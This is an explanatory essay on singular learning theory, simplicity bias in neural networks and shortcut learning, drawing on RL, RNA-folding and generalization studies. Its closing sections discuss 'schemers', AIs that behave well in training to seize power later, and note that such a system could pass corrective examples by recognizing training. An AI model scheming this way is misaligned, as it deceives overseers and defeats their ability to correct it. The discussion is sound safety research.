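In reinforcement learning, a network learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from rewards instead of labeled examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free-energy formula to this setting. It replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the policy's expected reward. The theorem applies when actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy.

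Unlike the bracket task, this is mainly a test of how λ trades off against performance. As with the polygons in Chen and colleagues' toy model, the posterior switches from a simpler policy to a more complex one with lower regret when

n / log n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

where *n* is the number of episodes. From this, Elliott and colleagues predicted that training would move through plateaus, with regret falling and λ rising at each jump.

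They tested the prediction on a mouse that looks for cheese in a grid of 11 by 11 cells. The reward is smaller the longer the mouse takes. In the main setting, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The networks typically went through three stages:

| Stage | Policy | Mean estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
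| 2 | Go to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

The means come from 25 networks. Regret fell at each step as λ rose. The stages that appeared depended on the setting. When the cheese was always in the corner, the mouse learned to go there and kept going there after the researchers moved the cheese. When the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere, the stages that favor the corner did not appear. When the penalty for delay was very small, networks took longer to reach the second stage, and in some settings they went directly from the first to the third.

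The effect of delay fits the formula, because a smaller penalty for delay reduces the difference in regret between policies and so postpones the switch. But a smaller penalty would also weaken the gradient toward the better policy, so one would expect slower learning even if λ played no role.

The theory predicted the direction of the change in λ, but Elliott and colleagues measured λ at checkpoints they had already assigned to stages. They also chose the main setting because it produced the most runs with both transitions. They did not compare the times of the jumps with the formula. That comparison would require a way to convert training steps into an amount of data for the posterior. If the first two stages differed in regret by 0.01, the measured λ difference of 98 between them would put the switch at about 114,000 episodes, ignoring constants.

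λ also fell gradually during the third stage in every run, although the policy and its regret barely changed. This is closer to a comparison between equally good solutions. Larsson writes that there is little reason in advance to expect methods like SGD to prefer singular solutions, but the drift in Larsson's model would produce a decline of this kind. Elliott and colleagues interpret it as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. Even if they are right, a preference among representations of one policy might not extend to a choice between policies that behave differently.

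## Which kinds of learned behavior does this favor?

Functions that occupy a large parameter volume tend to be simple, so a preference for large volume is mostly a preference for simple functions. Simple functions often generalize well. But a shortcut can be simpler than the rule the network's developers intended, and then the same preference favors the shortcut.

### Frequent outputs are simple

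The Kolmogorov complexity of an output *x*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. (This K is unrelated to the excess loss K of earlier sections.) Martin and colleagues explain its relevance to evolution by imagining a monkey hitting random keys on a keyboard with *M* keys. The monkey has a 1 in M^1000 chance of typing a given string of 1,000 digits. If a computer instead runs whatever the monkey types as a program, the monkey can produce the 1,000-digit string 010101… by typing the 21 characters `print "01" 500 times;`, which has a chance of 1 in M^21. Mutations are like typing programs at random, since they change the instructions for building a phenotype rather than the phenotype itself.

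Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a bound of this kind for a wide class of maps:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a K(x) + b)

Here P(*x*) is the probability that a random input gives the output *x*, and the constants *a* and *b* depend on the map but not on *x*. P(*x*) is the phenotype frequency when the inputs are genotypes, and the functional volume when they are network parameters.

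The proof constructs a description of each output from its frequency. A short program can run through every input, list the outputs with their probabilities, and assign shorter code words to the more frequent ones. If one input in 1,024 produces an output, that output gets a code word of about 11 bits. The program and the code word together describe the output, so an output can be frequent only if it has a short description.

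That program has to contain the map, so the bound is useful only if the map is itself simple. The map must also have many outputs, and far more inputs than outputs. Since no program can compute K(x) in general, Dingle and colleagues estimate it by how well an output compresses. This estimate can be too high. For example, standard compressors shorten the digits of π no more than random digits, although a short program generates them.

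Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on the folding of RNA of length 55 and on models of the daily biological clock, plant growth and financial trading. The most probable outputs were simple in all four. Their most informative test used a map defined by a matrix of random numbers. Over half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so this map was as uneven as the RNA map, but its frequent outputs were not especially simple. A matrix with a short description did favor simple outputs. Unequal neutral sets are therefore not enough to produce a bias toward simplicity.

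The biomorphs also fit the bound. The natural RNA structures discussed earlier are both frequent and highly compressible, and *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* reports the same bias in clusters of proteins.

A version of the bound for single mutations is more relevant to evolution, because waiting times depend on φ, the probability of mutating from one particular phenotype to another. This version replaces K(x) with the extra information needed to describe the new phenotype given the old one, so a complex phenotype can still be accessible from one that resembles it. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on five maps, including a model of how seals' teeth develop. The bias appeared in all of them except perhaps a model of protein folding, but the bound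 rarely passed all three of the paper's accuracy tests.

### Simplicity in random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied the idea to neural networks. They drew random parameters for the seven-digit task from the first section, and the functions that came up most often were all simple. Extrapolating from the functions they saw, they estimated that functional volumes span 39 orders of magnitude.

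Earlier experiments left open whether the bias toward simple functions causes good generalization, because the bias was hard to change in networks with ReLU units. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied it in deep tanh networks, where larger random weights make the bias weaker. They trained networks with a strong or a weak bias on 64 of the 128 possible seven-digit binary strings and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors when the correct function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

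Mingard and colleagues estimate that even with the weaker bias, the simplest functions had about 10²⁵ times the average volume. But the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. If the volume of each function falls like 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and random parameters are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. If the volume falls only like 2^(−0.9K), a function that is 100 bits more complex than another has 2⁹⁰ times less volume, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions like it, so as a group they take up about 1,000 times more space. The trends nearly canceled in the networks with the stronger bias.

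Peleg and Hein found that larger starting weights can also hurt training directly, but this probably does not explain most of the effect. Mingard and colleagues combined the volumes from random sampling with the chance that a function fits the training data, and this predicted the main trends in the complexity of what trained networks learned. They saw similar patterns on images, where they could not calculate the prediction.

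### Simple outputs can be rare

The bound implies that a function with a large volume is simple, but a simple function can still have a tiny volume.

In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) compare two structures of RNA of length 15, `((.(.(...).).))` and `.((.((...)).)).`. Both are symmetric, have four pairs, and are equally complex by the paper's measure, but the second is about 560 times as frequent. Two pairs in the first structure have no neighboring pair to stabilize them, so only unusually orderly sequences fold into it.

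Outputs far below the bound can be numerous, but together they take up little of the search space. Dingle and colleagues show that all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(1−Δ), up to a constant factor, which is 0.2% for Δ = 10. A random draw will therefore usually produce an output close to the bound. But we can't conclude that a particular output, such as the behavior we want from a network, is close to the bound. The architecture may rarely produce that behavior even if it is easy to describe.

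### Is a low λ a kind of simplicity?

The bound concerns volume rather than λ. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects λ to program length through the Solomonoff distribution, M. M assigns each string the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits as its program, prints output beginning with that string. Strings with short programs have a high M, so −log M measures how hard a string is to describe.

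Troiani and Murfet take a statistical model and construct one fixed program that generates data from it. The program chooses parameters gradually. Before it generates example number *t*, it narrows the region it has chosen at random until the log-probability of any outcome varies by at most 1/t² within that region. It then draws the example using the parameters at the center. The errors add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.64, however long the program runs. Its probability of producing a given data set therefore matches the model's Bayesian probability to within a factor of about 5.2. Watanabe's formula then gives

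−log M(data) ≤ n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

λ log *n* is part of the description length in one way of describing the data. With 10,000 examples, increasing λ by 1 lengthens the description as much as adding 13 bits of program would. With a million examples, it is equivalent to adding 20 bits.

This is only an upper limit, because a much shorter program might produce the same data by a method that the network can imitate only with many finely tuned parameters. The bounded term also includes the length of the model's description. In the contrived model of Lau and colleagues, a random lookup table has a lower λ than the identity function. This is consistent with the theorem, because the table is written into the model and its length counts toward the bounded term. A solution with a low λ therefore takes little information to specify once the architecture is given,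 but it may not have a short program.

### Skalse's criticism

The summary of a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, states that singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalize, based on the degeneracy of their solutions. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory does not explain this, because the functions a Bayesian learner prefers depend on its prior and its parameter-function map, and the general theorems hold for almost any choice of either. The theorems therefore also apply to models that prefer complicated functions and generalize badly from small data sets.

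Skalse's example is a polynomial of degree four with 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of *x* is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for *x*⁴. The only training point is (1, 1), which the constant 1 and *x*⁴ both fit. Skalse argues that *x*⁴ has the lower λ, although the constant is simpler.

The example does not seem to work as described. With that one training point, λ is 1/2 at every solution. If more data determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial. The multiplicity is then 11 for the constant and 7 for *x*⁴, which slightly favors the constant. But the general point still holds, because the lookup-table model has the mismatch that Skalse wanted to show.

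In his replies to the post, Murfet accepts that such models exist. He describes Kolmogorov complexity as how much information it takes to specify a program from scratch, and λ as how much it takes to refine parameters that are already almost right. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all, but grants that it has no deep answer to why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. He does think it narrows that second question to why networks reach a low loss with a low λ on such data.

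Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected in the same discussion that λ does depend on the parameter-function map. That is true of the value of λ in any given model, but Skalse complains that the theorems do not give its value for a neural network or explain why low values should go with the functions that people find plausible.

By the end, the two sides disagreed more about what to study next than about the mathematics. Skalse, a co-author of the study that trained a million networks, would start from the parameter-function map and its bias toward simple functions. Skalse also said that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks. In the small tanh network, for example, a function that needs only one of the two hidden units has a lower λ because the spare unit leaves parameters free.

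Skalse's other main objection is to relying on the limit of unlimited data, where even classical theory predicts good generalization. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that with finite data, the approximation error could be exponentially large in the number of parameters. Murfet thinks this should be settled by experiment and points to the toy model of superposition, where the free-energy formula worked with a few hundred examples.

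### Must the most degenerate solution be readable?

It would be useful for safety if low λ favored mechanisms people can understand. Levine turned this into an open problem about the remainder task from the grokking study, with any odd number *p* as the divisor. Each hidden unit looks up one value for each input number, adds the two values and squares the sum.

In one known family of perfect solutions, the values in each unit's lookup tables follow a sine wave of a single frequency, and the units combine these waves to produce the right answer. Researchers found essentially this method when they analyzed trained networks. Levine asks whether, within a bounded region containing such a solution, every perfect solution with the lowest λ has this form, ignoring units that contribute nothing. The first case to settle is *p* = 5 with nine hidden units.

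A proof would connect low λ to a readable mechanism for one task. A counterexample would be a solution that works differently from the wave method but is at least as degenerate. Neither would be direct evidence about whether a network has learned the right task, because all of these solutions answer every possible question correctly.

### Shortcuts and intended rules

When training covers only some of the possible inputs, a shortcut can fit the training data as well as the intended rule does. Levine notes that singular learning theory does not imply that the intended rule is the more degenerate of the two.

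Simplicity sometimes favors the intended rule. A network that has learned to add doesn't need to store each sum separately, so the general rule has a shorter description than a table of memorized answers. In the coin game, simplicity probably favors the shortcut, since "move right" does not require the agent to recognize a coin. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that we should be suspicious of simple solutions to hard problems. If a problem took evolution millions of years to solve, a trivial solution that scores well probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. The paper uses a small network to detect shortcuts, since whatever a small network can learn may be too easy.

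Which behaviors are easy to learn also depends on how the network's inputs are encoded. In another open problem, Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and asks how likely training is to produce "move right" if the coin is somewhere else in a small fraction of episodes. For linear policies, the input encoding determines which rule the network learns, whatever its random initial weights. The problem is still open for networks with a hidden layer of finite width, even with only two hidden units.

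The free-energy formula gives a rough estimate of how much contrary evidence it takes for the posterior to stop favoring the shortcut. As calculated earlier, with 10,000 examples a λ lower by 5 can offset an extra loss of 0.0046 per example, or about 46 in total. If each episode with a moved coin adds 1 to the shortcut's loss, about 46 such episodes, less than half a percent of the data, would cancel that advantage. A shortcut that is confidently wrong loses more each time, so fewer would be enough. SGD may need more, or may never switch once it has settled on the shortcut, as it never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon in the toy model.

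### Variation that selection cannot see

Biologists know a similar problem as cryptic genetic variation, meaning genetic differences that have no visible effect under normal conditions but matter when conditions change. In *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, Rutherford and Lindquist (1998) impaired Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins work properly, in fruit flies. The flies developed abnormalities in nearly every part of the adult body. Which abnormalities appeared depended on the strain, because they came from genetic differences the flies already carried.

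A neutral set is neutral only relative to an environment. Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, let populations of an RNA enzyme accumulate mutations while selecting for its original activity, then required the enzyme to work on a new chemical target. These populations adapted faster than one without the accumulated variation, because some members already happened to suit the new task.

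The counterpart in machine learning is a group of networks, like the bracket networks, that give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs. Training cannot correct a difference that has no effect on the loss, just as selection cannot remove one that has no effect on survival.

Degeneracy can even cause such differences. Researchers measure λ on the training distribution, so a parameter that has no effect there counts as free, as do the weights attached to the unused pixels in the digit images. If a later image has ink on those pixels, the network's answer may depend on whatever values those weights happen to have. A solution can thus be highly degenerate partly because training has left its behavior on unfamiliar inputs undetermined.

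The parallel is limited because a developer usually deploys one network, with whatever hidden differences it has. The RNA populations benefited because they contained many variants at once, and selection could pick out the useful ones.

### Counting possible goals

One argument for expecting dangerous AI is based on the number of goals an AI could have. Most possible goals are bad from a human point of view, and many of them are compatible with good behavior in training, so a trained AI will probably have a bad one.

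Joe Carlsmith examines a version of this in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate such a plan, whereas an AI that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. So more kinds of schemer than non-schemer would score well in training, which seems to suggest that training will produce a schemer. Carlsmith relies on a looser form of the argument, that because there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is reason to think training avoids it. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed AI trained with standard methods.

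Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. In the even-or-odd digit task, only 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 test images have two errors or fewer. If every labeling were equally likely, a network would do that well about four times in 10²⁷ attempts, but the trained networks averaged 1.88 errors. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting gives no reason to expect schemers, and they put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

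The evidence on functional volume shows they are right that one cannot count functions as if they were equally likely. But their example uses test images from the same source as the training images. An aligned AI and a schemer would both do well on that kind of test, so we cannot infer from neural networks' success on such tests whether training produces one or the other.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, responded that the argument should count ways of implementing a behavior, such as programs or parameter settings, instead of behaviors. Simple functions then get most of the weight, and the false prediction about generalization no longer follows. The question about goals becomes how the total volume of bad solutions compares with that of good ones.

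Suppose, for illustration, that volume halves with each extra bit of complexity, and that the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify. A bad goal that takes 40 bits would have about a thousandth of the intended goal's volume. A thousand such goals would together have roughly the same volume as the intended one, and a million would have more, so the number of bad goals can still matter. But a single bad goal that takes only 20 bits would have about a thousand times the volume of the intended one, even if it were the only bad goal that fit the data.

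The second possibility is close to what Carlsmith calls the simplicity argument. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, including very simple ones, while the goal developers intend may be complicated. He suspects the advantage of a simpler goal is small, because a capable AI already has the concepts to represent either goal and only has to point to the right one. A schemer also needs to reason about its training and decide when to behave well, which an honest system doesn't need to do. Any extra machinery for this would add constraints and reduce the schemer's volume.

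With large amounts of data, even a small difference in λ could be decisive, but nobody knows whether an aligned AI or a schemer would have the lower λ. The measurements of λ described so far compare only rules for brackets and routes through a small maze, and even there the link to what SGD learns is uncertain. Weighting by volume therefore removes the strongest reason to expect training to produce bad goals just because there are more of them, but it gives no reason to expect good ones.

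Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, see the preference for simplicity as dangerous in itself. If the aligned solution is more complex than another that performs about as well in training, the simpler one may displace it. They argue that alignment therefore requires a better understanding of how training data shape what a network learns. The bracket experiment gives some support to this approach, since changing the data was enough to eliminate one of the two rules.

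The natural remedy for an ordinary shortcut is to add examples on which it fails, like the episodes with a moved coin. This is harder with a schemer because, if it can tell that it is in training, it will behave well on the added examples too, and its loss will not rise.
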